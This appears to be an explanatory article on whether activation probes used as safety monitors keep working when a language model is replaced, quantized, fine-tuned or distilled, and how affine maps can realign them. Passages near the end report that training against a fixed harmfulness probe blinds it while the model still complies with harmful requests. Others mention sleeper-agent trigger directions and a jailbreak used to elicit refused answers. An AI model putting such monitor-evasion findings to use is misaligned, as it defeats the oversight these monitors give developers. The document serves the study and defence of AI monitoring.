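# Transferring concept classifiers between language models: direct reuse and affine alignment of activation spaces

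## Concept classifiers and why they belong to one model

A concept classifier is a small statistical model that takes the internal state of a language model as input and returns a score for some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. Researchers mostly call it a probe. Probes take little compute to train and almost none to run, and AI companies have begun to use them as monitors. But each probe works on the internal state of one model, and developers replace their models often. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, looked at four base models and noted that within months each had at least two successors, which are models made by training an existing one further. These included a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means further training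 on text that a stronger model wrote. Anyone who monitors the old model then has to find out whether the classifier still works on the new one, and what it would take to make it work.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. The list at any depth is therefore the initial list plus the updates from all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream.

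An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The width is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 5,120 in both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Layers mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. Most classifiers of prompts take their input there. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, use only the last token's activation, at a layer 60% of the way through the network.

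### How a linear classifier learns a concept

Training starts from labelled prompts. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words occur on both sides: "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, "How can I kill a person?" is not. Running each prompt through the model once and recording the activation at a chosen layer gives 450 vectors, each with a label. A linear classifier assigns a weight to every coordinate and adds an offset:

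score(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A high score means "unsafe". The score depends only on the activation's component along the direction w, so moving the activation any distance at right angles to w does not change the score.

Logistic regression is one of the two usual ways to choose w. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is necessary because there are thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, so many choices of w would fit the training prompts perfectly. Tsatsos also standardises the activations first, subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Those means and standard deviations are then part of the classifier and must be transferred with it.

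The mean-difference classifier is simpler. Its direction is the average activation of the unsafe prompts minus the average of the safe ones, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and it has no settings to tune. Alpman and Altun place it at one end of a scale. The classifier at the other end multiplies μ₁ − μ₀ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary little. Logistic regression makes roughly this correction implicitly. As its penalty grows, its direction approaches the difference of means, provided the data are centred and the classes are equal in size.

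The classifier also needs a layer. Tsatsos fitted a mean-difference classifier at every layer and kept the one that did best on held-out training prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which prompts were in the training set. A finished classifier therefore consists of a layer number, a rule for picking tokens, often a standardisation, d weights and an offset, all of which come from one model.

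### Classifiers in deployed systems

Google DeepMind has put such classifiers into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the deployment of misuse monitors in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes cost little to run because the monitored model has already computed its activations and the probe adds only a little arithmetic, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can double the bill. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a saving of six orders of magnitude for probes about as accurate as medium-sized language-model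 monitors.

The best Gemini probes were not plain linear classifiers. When trained only on short prompts, a linear classifier that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the selected probe, which scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. Nearly all the experiments on moving classifiers between models use linear classifiers, for which the effect of a change of coordinates is easy to calculate exactly. Their results apply to production monitors only to the extent that those monitors behave like linear classifiers.

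### Measuring a classifier: AUROC and retention

The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If three unsafe prompts score 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and three safe prompts score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2, the first unsafe prompt scores higher than all three safe ones, and the other two each score higher than two. The unsafe prompt therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means that the classifier ranks the classes backwards.

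AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks prompts, so it doesn't depend on the offset b or on the threshold above which a filter would block a prompt. A deployed filter needs such a threshold, though. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and on the same model it caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. A good AUROC after a transfer therefore doesn't show that the threshold will still work.

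To judge a classifier that has moved, one needs a standard of comparison. The model on which the classifier was trained is the source model, and the model to which it moves is the target model. A native classifier is one that learned from the target model's own activations and labels. Retention is the share of the native classifier's AUROC above chance that the transferred classifier keeps:

retention = (AUROC of transferred − 0.5) / (AUROC of native − 0.5)

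In one of Tsatsos's tests, a classifier from Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.897 on a distilled successor, whose native classifier reached 0.930. Subtracting the chance score of 0.5 from each gives a retention of 0.397/0.430, or 92%. Dividing the AUROCs directly would give 96%, but this overstates retention because a random classifier would score 54%.

The retention figure depends heavily on the baseline classifier. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each text by its distances to a fixed set of other texts and train classifiers on those distances. A transferred classifier of this kind scored 0.780 at predicting whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. They report 88.1% retention relative to a classifier of the same kind trained on the target model, which scored 0.818.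 An ordinary native classifier trained on raw activations scored only 0.779, and retention relative to it is slightly above 100%.

### The same information in other coordinates

If the source and target models differ in width, the classifier cannot produce a score, because the dot product of 3,584 weights and 4,096 activation values is undefined. Even when the widths match, a deeper problem remains, which a two-coordinate model can illustrate.

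Suppose the first coordinate of the source model's activations is 2 for harmful text and −2 for harmless text, and the second is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement. The classifier for harmfulness is then w = (1, 0) with b = 0. The target model contains the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so the point (x, y) in the source appears at (−y, x) in the target.

| Text | Source activation | Score in source | Target activation | Score in target |
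|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Harmful statement | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Harmless question | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| Harmless statement | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

In the source model the AUROC is 1. In the target model, the harmful texts score −1 and 1, and so do the harmless ones. Of the four pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, the classifier ranks one correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on two, so the AUROC is 0.5. Noise doesn't explain this drop, because the classifier now separates statements from questions without error, which is the distinction the target's first coordinate encodes. The target model also keeps all the information about harmfulness, since a classifier with weights (0, 1), the old weights rotated by the same 90 degrees, gives every text its original score.

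Smaller rotations do less damage. Rotating the axes by an angle θ leaves a fraction cos θ of the distance between the class averages along the old direction. At 30 degrees that fraction is 87%, and the ranking in this example would still be perfect. But when two models' coordinates are unrelated, the angle is typically close to 90 degrees, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is usually around 1/64.

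We can rotate the residual stream of a real transformer in the same way, by applying a rotation Q after every matrix that writes into the stream and undoing it before every matrix that reads from it. The rotation then cancels before any nonlinear step inside a layer. Most recent models also apply RMSNorm between layers, which rescales a vector by its overall size. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. *SliceGPT* (2024) states as a theorem that the rotated network computes the same output as the original for every input. Any learned scaling of single coordinates inside RMSNorm would break this equivalence, but *QuaRot* (2024) explains that engineers can first absorb the scaling into the neighbouring weight matrices. Both papers use the rotation to make models smaller or more efficient to run. A user would see no difference after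 the rotation alone, but every classifier trained on the model beforehand would read the wrong directions.

The freedom to rotate has some limits. An older normalisation step, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of all coordinates, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a network with LayerNorm has to be rewritten in RMSNorm form before it can be rotated freely. Trained models also treat some coordinates differently from others, although the theory gives no reason for this. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes these special coordinates to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its steps separately for each dimension. Still, a special coordinate in one model need not have a counterpart at the same position in another.

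Lee and Kondor (2026) state the general rule in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that when the coordinates change, the classifier must change to match if its scores are to stay the same. Bakker and Louizos tested what happens when it doesn't. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B come from different developers but have the same width and number of layers, so a classifier from one runs on the other without an error. Ordinary linear classifiers moved between the two performed at chance. Classifiers on distances to shared texts, which do not depend on the choice of axes, transferred well, so the failure was largely due to the difference in coordinates. A successor model, by contrast, starts training from the source model's weights and therefore from its coordinates. How far it drifts from them is an empirical question.

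### Three options when the model changes

Direct transfer, the simplest option, applies the source model's classifier unchanged to the new model's activations. Aligned transfer first maps those activations into the source model's coordinates with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift), then applies the classifier. Fitting the map requires running a set of anchor texts through both models and pairing the two activations of each text. The third option is to train a native classifier for the new model from scratch.

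| Option | Labels | Texts to run | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | None | None | None |
| Aligned transfer | None | A few hundred, through both models | One affine map |
| Native classifier | A few hundred | The labelled texts, through the target | A new classifier, usually with a new search for the layer |

Direct transfer requires the two models to have equal widths and, in practice, the target to be derived from the source. Aligned transfer works across widths, but it requires either the ability to run the source model or saved activations from it on the anchor texts. Alpman and Altun fitted their maps on 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. After they combined the map and classifier into a single set of weights, monitoring required one dot product per prompt and 16 kilobytes of storage, the same as a native linear classifier.

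How hard it is to retrain a classifier for a new model depends almost entirely on the labels. If the original labelled prompts still exist and the label describes the prompt itself, retraining only requires running a few hundred texts through the new model and fitting a regression, which Alpman and Altun consider usually preferable. Sometimes the prompts have been lost, or privacy rules or a vendor's contract prevent access to them. If the label instead describes the model's behaviour, old labels are of little use. In Bakker and Louizos's safety experiments, each model wrote its own replies and a separate classifier model marked them as safe or unsafe, so every new model needed a new round of labelling.

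*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes steps to try before fully retraining a classifier that has stopped working after an update. In order of increasing effort, they are realigning the activations without labels, recalibrating the scores, and fitting a small classifier on a handful of labels. Whichever option one picks, the classifier still needs to be checked, and measuring its AUROC on the target model takes labelled examples. The table's zero under "labels" covers only applying a transferred classifier.

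## Direct transfer: using a classifier unchanged on another model

### Equal width and shared descent

Direct transfer copies every part of the source classifier, including its standardisation. If mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over the source model's training prompts, a target activation h receives the score

score(h) = w₁(h₁ − m₁)/s₁ + … + w_d(h_d − m_d)/s_d + b

Only h comes from the target model. This score can be computed if the two models have the same width, but it tracks the concept only if each direction in the target also carries roughly the information it carried in the source. The usual reason to expect this is shared descent, meaning that the target started training from the source's weights or that both started from a third model's weights.

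Bakker and Louizos moved classifiers without alignment from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B to layer 25 of Mistral-7B, and vice versa. The two models have the same width but no common ancestor, and the moved classifiers performed at chance. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, classifiers that predicted either the option the model would choose or the correct one had an average AUROC of 0.480 after the move, compared with 0.966 for native classifiers across all the models in the study. Classifiers that flagged unsafe replies averaged 0.497 after the move.

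Individual results varied widely around these averages. Those on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, and some differed a great deal between random seeds. A direction unrelated to the concept would produce this pattern, because it usually correlates by chance with the labels, and the correlation is as likely to be negative as positive. Reversing the sign of the classifier that scored 0.196 would give 0.804, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled examples from the target model.

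Sharing a base model helps a classifier transfer, even between models trained for different purposes. Tsatsos cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A direction that detected the trigger in one sleeper agent also worked in others with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but it didn't work across base models.

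### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos ran the most direct test of whether shared descent is enough for a classifier to work unchanged on another model. The source models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each was paired with two successors, a chat model from its own developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1. This distillation changed the models considerably. In a preliminary run, the cosine between a prompt's activations in the base and distilled models averaged between 0.79 and 0.96. For checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, the cosine stayed at 0.9998 or higher, and the AUROC of a transferred classifier changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left those checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed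 too little to test whether a classifier survives change.

The classifiers were logistic regressions trained to separate the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping safe prompts with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, to stop the classifiers from succeeding by memorising vocabulary. Each group served once as the test set, while the other seven were used to train the classifier and choose the layer. The models received all prompts as raw text, without the markers that normally frame a user's message to a chat model. The source and successor models therefore processed identical tokens, although the chat models ran outside their usual format.

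The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight rounds. The retention figures are calculated from the two AUROC columns before them. The rotation is explained below.

| Source model | Successor | Source classifier on source | Source classifier on successor | Native classifier on successor | Retention | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% | 34.9° |
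| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 93% | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 92% | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 95% | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 95% | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 94% | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 97% | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 98% | 17.1° |

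The first two AUROC columns show that the monitor hardly got worse when the model changed. Moving the classifier changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. AUROC can rise after transfer because the successors are slightly easier to read. In all eight cases, the native classifier did better on the successor than the source classifier had done on the source. Retraining would have raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033, which is the gap between the transferred and native classifiers.

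The usual confidence intervals for these numbers are too narrow, because any two of the eight rounds share six of their seven training groups and their results are therefore not independent. Even these intervals allow for a loss of up to 0.045 on one distilled model, so Tsatsos claims only "similar observed accuracy", not equivalence. An average can also hide large losses on particular groups of prompts. When Tsatsos repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model family, the classifier moved from Llama-3.1-8B to its distilled successor lost 0.019 on average. It lost 0.125 on questions about historical events and 0.062 on questions about privacy, while the other six groups gained slightly on average.

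A second test used prompts from OR-Bench that no classifier had seen in training: 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The classifiers did much worse on these prompts, with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 even on the source models. Transfer again changed the AUROC little, by −0.015 to +0.042 for the distilled models and by +0.011 to +0.053 for the chat models.

But direct transfer looks less favourable on OR-Bench when compared with native classifiers than the changes in score suggest. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the transferred classifier rose from 0.669 to 0.693, while a native one reached 0.752, a retention of 77%. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the transferred classifier scored 0.755 and the native one 0.815, a retention of 81%. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the transferred classifier beat the native one, by 0.763 to 0.735. Retention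 on the distilled models was 94% to 99%. Instruction tuning appears to have made the concept easier to detect from some chat models' activations on unfamiliar prompts, but a classifier from the base model captures only part of that improvement.

### How far the direction rotated

Tsatsos also measured how much the representation of harmfulness rotated between the source model and its successor. The rotation is the angle between the two models' "safety directions", each of which is the direction of a mean-difference classifier fitted to the training prompts. Tsatsos first divided both models' activations by the source's standard deviation for each coordinate. Without this step, a few coordinates with very large values dominate the result, and the cosine of this angle for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were in the training set.

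The angles were 30.5 to 35.1 degrees after distillation and 17.1 to 33.6 degrees after instruction tuning. A rotation appeared at every layer of every network, so the choice of layer doesn't explain it.

Distillation rotates any direction built like the safety direction by roughly 30 to 35 degrees in these models, so a rotation of that size does not show that distillation specifically disturbed how the model represents harm. Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions, built in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from the 35 ways to divide the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three came from simple features of the wording: an opening "How", a capitalised word anywhere but at the start, and above-median length. In three of the model families, distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than any of the 35 directions from the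 divisions, and in the fourth slightly less than any of them, with cosines that differed by only about 0.01. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

The size of the rotation did not predict the effect on the classifier. In the distilled models, the direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees and the classifier's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. AUROC changed by +0.006 and +0.027 in the two chat models whose direction rotated by only 17 degrees, and by −0.006 in the chat model with a rotation of 34 degrees.

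### What a rotation should cost

A short calculation gives the accuracy a classifier should lose if rotation is the only problem. Suppose that in the successor the safe and unsafe prompts form two Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that their centres are Dσ apart. The best direction for a classifier runs from one centre to the other, and along it the class means are D standard deviations apart.

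If the old classifier's direction makes an angle θ with this line, projecting the class averages onto that direction reduces the distance between them from Dσ to Dσ cos θ. The spread stays at σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in all directions. The separation is therefore D cos θ, so the transferred classifier keeps a fraction cos θ of the available separation.

Separation determines AUROC. Pick one unsafe and one safe prompt at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is Gaussian with mean Dσ, and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

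AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to D/√2 = 1.476, so D is 2.09. After a rotation of 30 degrees the separation is 2.09 × 0.866 = 1.81, and Φ(1.81/√2) is about 0.90. The classifier has lost 13% of its separation but only 0.03 of AUROC. The same steps give the other rows:

| Angle | Share of separation kept | AUROC, starting from 0.93 |
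|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.93 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.92 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.90 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.89 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.77 |
| 80° | 17% | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

The loss is small at moderate angles because the cosine falls slowly at first and because a classifier with an AUROC of 0.93 ranks most pairs correctly by a wide margin, so shrinking all the margins by 13% reverses few pairs. Neither reason holds beyond about 60 degrees. Unrelated models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B typically have almost perpendicular directions, which puts them near the bottom of the table.

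### Why the measured loss was smaller still

Tsatsos inverted the AUROC formula to convert each measured AUROC into a separation, then divided the transferred classifier's separation by the native classifier's. Based on the angles, 82% to 86% of the separation should remain for the four distilled models. The measured shares were 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, higher than predicted in every family, by 6 to 16 percentage points.

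The calculation assumed that activations spread equally in every direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Standardising doesn't remove this unevenness, because it equalises the spread of single coordinates but not of directions that combine many coordinates. For example, suppose the activations within each class have a spread of 1 along one direction and 5 along a second. In the source model, the class averages differ by 2 along the first direction and not at all along the second. The classifier reads only the first direction, so its separation is 2/1 = 2.

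Suppose further training leaves that difference unchanged and adds a difference of 1.15 along the second direction. This turns the line between the class averages by 30 degrees, since tan 30° ≈ 1.15/2. The old classifier's separation is still 2, because movement at right angles to its weights doesn't change its scores. A native classifier could also use the second direction, but the new difference is small compared with the spread of 5 there, so the best separation it can reach is √(2² + (1.15/5)²) = 2.01. The old classifier therefore keeps 99% of the available separation, rather than the 87% expected from the angle (cos 30°).

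If the clouds were round, the second direction would also have a spread of 1, and a native classifier would reach √(2² + 1.15²) = 2.31. The old classifier would score the same as before, but its share would be 87%. So even when the prediction holds, a share below 100% may mean that the native classifier has improved rather than that the old one has become worse.

Tsatsos offers only the first part of this explanation, that some of the rotation lies in directions the classifier doesn't use, and calls the finding exploratory. The finding is based on four model families (p = 0.035), and for three of them the uncertainty of the individual estimate is at least as large as the excess. The chat models show no consistent pattern, with shares ranging from 7 percentage points below the prediction to 8 above it. The excess may also arise partly because a native classifier trained on about 400 prompts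 falls short of the best possible one, which makes any transferred classifier look better by comparison.

Comparing the weights of two classifiers is even less informative than comparing safety directions. The cosine between the weights of the source classifier and those of the classifier trained on the distilled model was only 0.67 to 0.77, or angles of roughly 40 to 48 degrees. Two logistic regressions can differ this much without disagreeing about many prompts, and Tsatsos did not measure how far apart two classifiers trained on the same model would be. An auditor can therefore learn little from a large angle about whether the old classifier works, and has to test it on labelled prompts.

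### Autoencoders and regressions reused on chat models

Researchers had earlier asked whether sparse autoencoders could be reused unchanged on another model. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature. Like a classifier, it is tied to the coordinates of the model it was trained on. The usual test replaces a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and measures how much of its ability to predict the next word the model keeps. Tsatsos cites a 2024 result in which an autoencoder from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of this ability in the chat version, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat version itself. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base model's autoencoder rebuilt the chat model's activations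 poorly.

Later work looked at what changes even when reuse succeeds. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines features the base model already has and changes when they are active. For instance, they found features in base autoencoders that came to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and intervening on these features changed whether the model refused. Tsatsos reports from the same work that base autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% less well than base activations across model pairs from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families.

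This evidence is encouraging but indirect for classifiers. Reconstructing a whole activation, as an autoencoder must, is harder than reading one direction. However, the autoencoder's score is an average over everything in the activation, so an error of a few percent could include most of the information about a single concept. Feature drift also implies that a direction can still represent a concept after its typical values shift. The classifier might then rank prompts correctly but need a different threshold.

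Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested direct transfer on quantities that chat models refuse to discuss, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The base versions of two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B answered questions about these quantities freely. Shrivastava and Holtzman gave the base model the neutral sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, recorded the last token's activation, and fitted a linear regression to predict the base model's own numerical answer. They then applied the regression unchanged to the chat model's activations for the same sentences and compared its predictions with the answers the chat model gave under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

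For many of the quantities, regressions trained on the base model predicted the chat model's answers about as well as regressions trained on the chat model, with the best results for countries. They did much worse on others, especially for political figures and invented personal names. In many of these cases, the regression trained on the chat model also did poorly, so there was little to transfer. Performance was measured by the correlation between predicted and actual answers, which, like AUROC, is unaffected by any overall shift in the scores.

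The regression was trained to predict the base model's answers but tested on the chat model's. A low correlation could therefore mean either that the direction had changed or that instruction tuning had changed the answers. Tsatsos's experiment avoids this ambiguity because its labels describe the prompt and stay the same for every model.

### Updates that break a classifier

A classifier can work less well even on a model derived from the one it was trained on. The clearest losses come from a test by Bakker and Louizos, who followed a set-up from Duan. They trained ordinary linear classifiers on XSTest for the chat models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models in two ways. The first was quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The second was brief fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples meant to teach refusal, using LoRA, which trains a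 small correction to the weights while leaving the originals unchanged, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The table shows the average change in AUROC over six layers, in hundredths.

| Change to the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 bits | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −8.1 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −8.0 | −5.1 |
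| QLoRA, 256 examples | −9.3 | −4.8 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −9.8 | −5.8 |

Quantization had almost no effect on the performance of the larger model's classifiers. The smaller model's classifiers dropped by 0.02 to 0.04, mostly at a single layer. Fine-tuning for refusal reduced performance more on both models, and doubling the number of examples did not consistently make the drop larger.

Training on a few hundred refusal examples harmed transfer more than training on the 800,000 samples behind the distilled models. The content of the training is a more plausible cause than the choice of layers. Refusal examples teach a model to treat harmful requests differently, which is the distinction the classifier detects, whereas the distillation data consisted largely of reasoning. Layer choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Bakker and Louizos averaged over six fixed layers while Tsatsos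 selected a good one, but when Tsatsos transferred mean-difference classifiers at every layer of every network, the largest loss was 0.030. Bakker and Louizos also started from chat models, and one of theirs was smaller than any of Tsatsos's. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time.

Losses can also differ sharply from layer to layer. Das and Fioretto (*NEUROFILTER*, 2026) trained classifiers to detect users trying to extract private information that an AI assistant holds but shouldn't disclose to them. They moved the classifiers from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version. Several of the later layers kept a high accuracy, but most layers lost some, and the results were similar for a coding model and for Qwen2.5-14B. They measured accuracy at a threshold, so part of the loss may come from a shift in the scores that wouldn't have affected AUROC. Such a shift probably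 doesn't explain the whole loss, because the gap between the scores of malicious and harmless prompts also became noisier. They recommend retraining the classifiers after any fine-tuning of the model, because it takes little compute. Anyone who can't retrain will find it hard to choose a layer, because high accuracy on the source model doesn't show which layers will keep it after transfer.

The same kind of fine-tuning can make a classifier much worse on one model and barely affect it on another. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on texts describing an invented state of affairs to change what it treats as true. They fitted classifiers for true and false statements on the original chat model, then used them unchanged on the fine-tuned model to separate real people,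 companies and products from fictional ones. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

The difference between the two models is hard to explain by how much their beliefs changed, since both began to treat fiction as fact when asked. The gap between the probabilities they gave to real and fictional things being real shrank from 85 to 39 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and from 87 to 50 in Llama-3.3-70B. How the training was applied also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues trained the same kind of correction on the base version of Qwen3-14B and then added it to the chat model's weights, the old classifiers scored 0.75 instead of 0.65.

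Direct transfer has the worst prospects when developers use the classifier itself as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments in which a classifier for harmfulness scored every token that a model wrote, and fine-tuning penalised high scores. With a single linear classifier, the penalty on an activation h is

max(0, 1 + w·h + b)

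Wherever this penalty is above zero, its gradient with respect to h is w. Training therefore pushes activations in the direction −w, the direction in which the classifier's score falls fastest. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such tendency, and much of the movement it causes can be at right angles to w, which leaves the score unchanged.

When the classifier stayed fixed during this training, it stopped detecting harmfulness and the penalty went to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. The harmfulness of their answers to 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the classifier after each training step reduced the harmful answers, although many of the new responses were garbled text. Classifiers fitted from scratch to the models trained with refitting could still detect harmfulness, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the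 two original models. In a parallel experiment on dishonesty, new classifiers reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model.

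## Affine equivalence: why a linear map between two models might exist

Aligned transfer can work only if an affine map converts the target model's activations to the source model's, at least approximately and in the directions the classifier uses. Such a map may not exist, because the target might encode a concept in a form that no affine map can convert, or might not encode it at all. A theorem guarantees a map in one idealised case, but in all other cases the evidence comes from experiments.

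### The readout theorem

A language model turns its final activation h into predictions with a readout matrix U, which has one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with h, so the vector Uh lists the scores of all next tokens. Lee and Kondor proved that if two models always produce the same scores, a single invertible linear map connects their final activations.

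Write U_S and h_S(x) for the source model's readout matrix and its final activation on text x, and U_T and h_T(x) for the target's. The theorem has three premises:

- The scores are identical, so U_S h_S(x) = U_T h_T(x) for every text x.
- Both models have width d, and each readout matrix contains d linearly independent rows.
- The activations span all d dimensions.

Exactly one matrix M then satisfies h_S(x) = M h_T(x) for every text, and M is invertible.

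The proof needs only basic linear algebra. Choose d tokens whose rows in U_S are linearly independent. Stack those rows into a square matrix L_S, and stack the same tokens' rows from U_T into L_T. Equal scores on these tokens mean that L_S h_S(x) = L_T h_T(x). Since L_S has independent rows, it has an inverse, and

h_S(x) = L_S⁻¹ L_T h_T(x)

The matrix M = L_S⁻¹ L_T doesn't depend on x, so the same matrix works for every text. M is invertible if L_T is, and L_T is invertible because its rows are independent. If some nontrivial combination of those rows were zero, the same combination of scores would be zero on every text in both models. Because the source activations span the space, the same combination of L_S's rows would also be zero, which contradicts their independence. M is unique because any other matrix that works for every text would agree with it on a set of activations that spans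 the space.

In an example with two coordinates and three tokens, the activations for text A are (3, 2) in the source model and (2, 1) in the target model. For text B, they are (1, −2) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row in source readout | Row in target readout | Score on text A | Score on text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 5 | −1 |

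Both models give every score in the table. In the source, the scores of tokens 1 and 2 are simply the two coordinates of the activation. In the target, the same two scores are h₁ + h₂ and 2h₂. The map is therefore

M(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + h₂, 2h₂)

The map sends text A's target activation (2, 1) to its source activation (3, 2), and text B's target activation (2, −1) to its source activation (1, −2). A source classifier with weights (1, 0) scores text A at 3 and text B at 1. Applied directly to the target's activations, it scores both texts at 2, so it does not separate them. Applied after the map, it scores them at 3 and 1 again.

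The activations of the two texts are 97 degrees apart in the source model and 53 degrees apart in the target model, so this map is not a rotation, which would preserve the angle. The theorem allows any invertible matrix, including ones that stretch and shear the space.

### Softmax and bias terms

Users of a model usually see probabilities, which the softmax function computes by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two models with equal probabilities may have scores that differ by a number that is the same for every token but can vary from text to text. Subtracting token 1's score from all the others removes this number. The same proof then applies to the score differences, provided that the differences between readout rows also span d dimensions, so one linear map still connects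 the activations. The only extra freedom is that the readout rows may all shift by the same vector.

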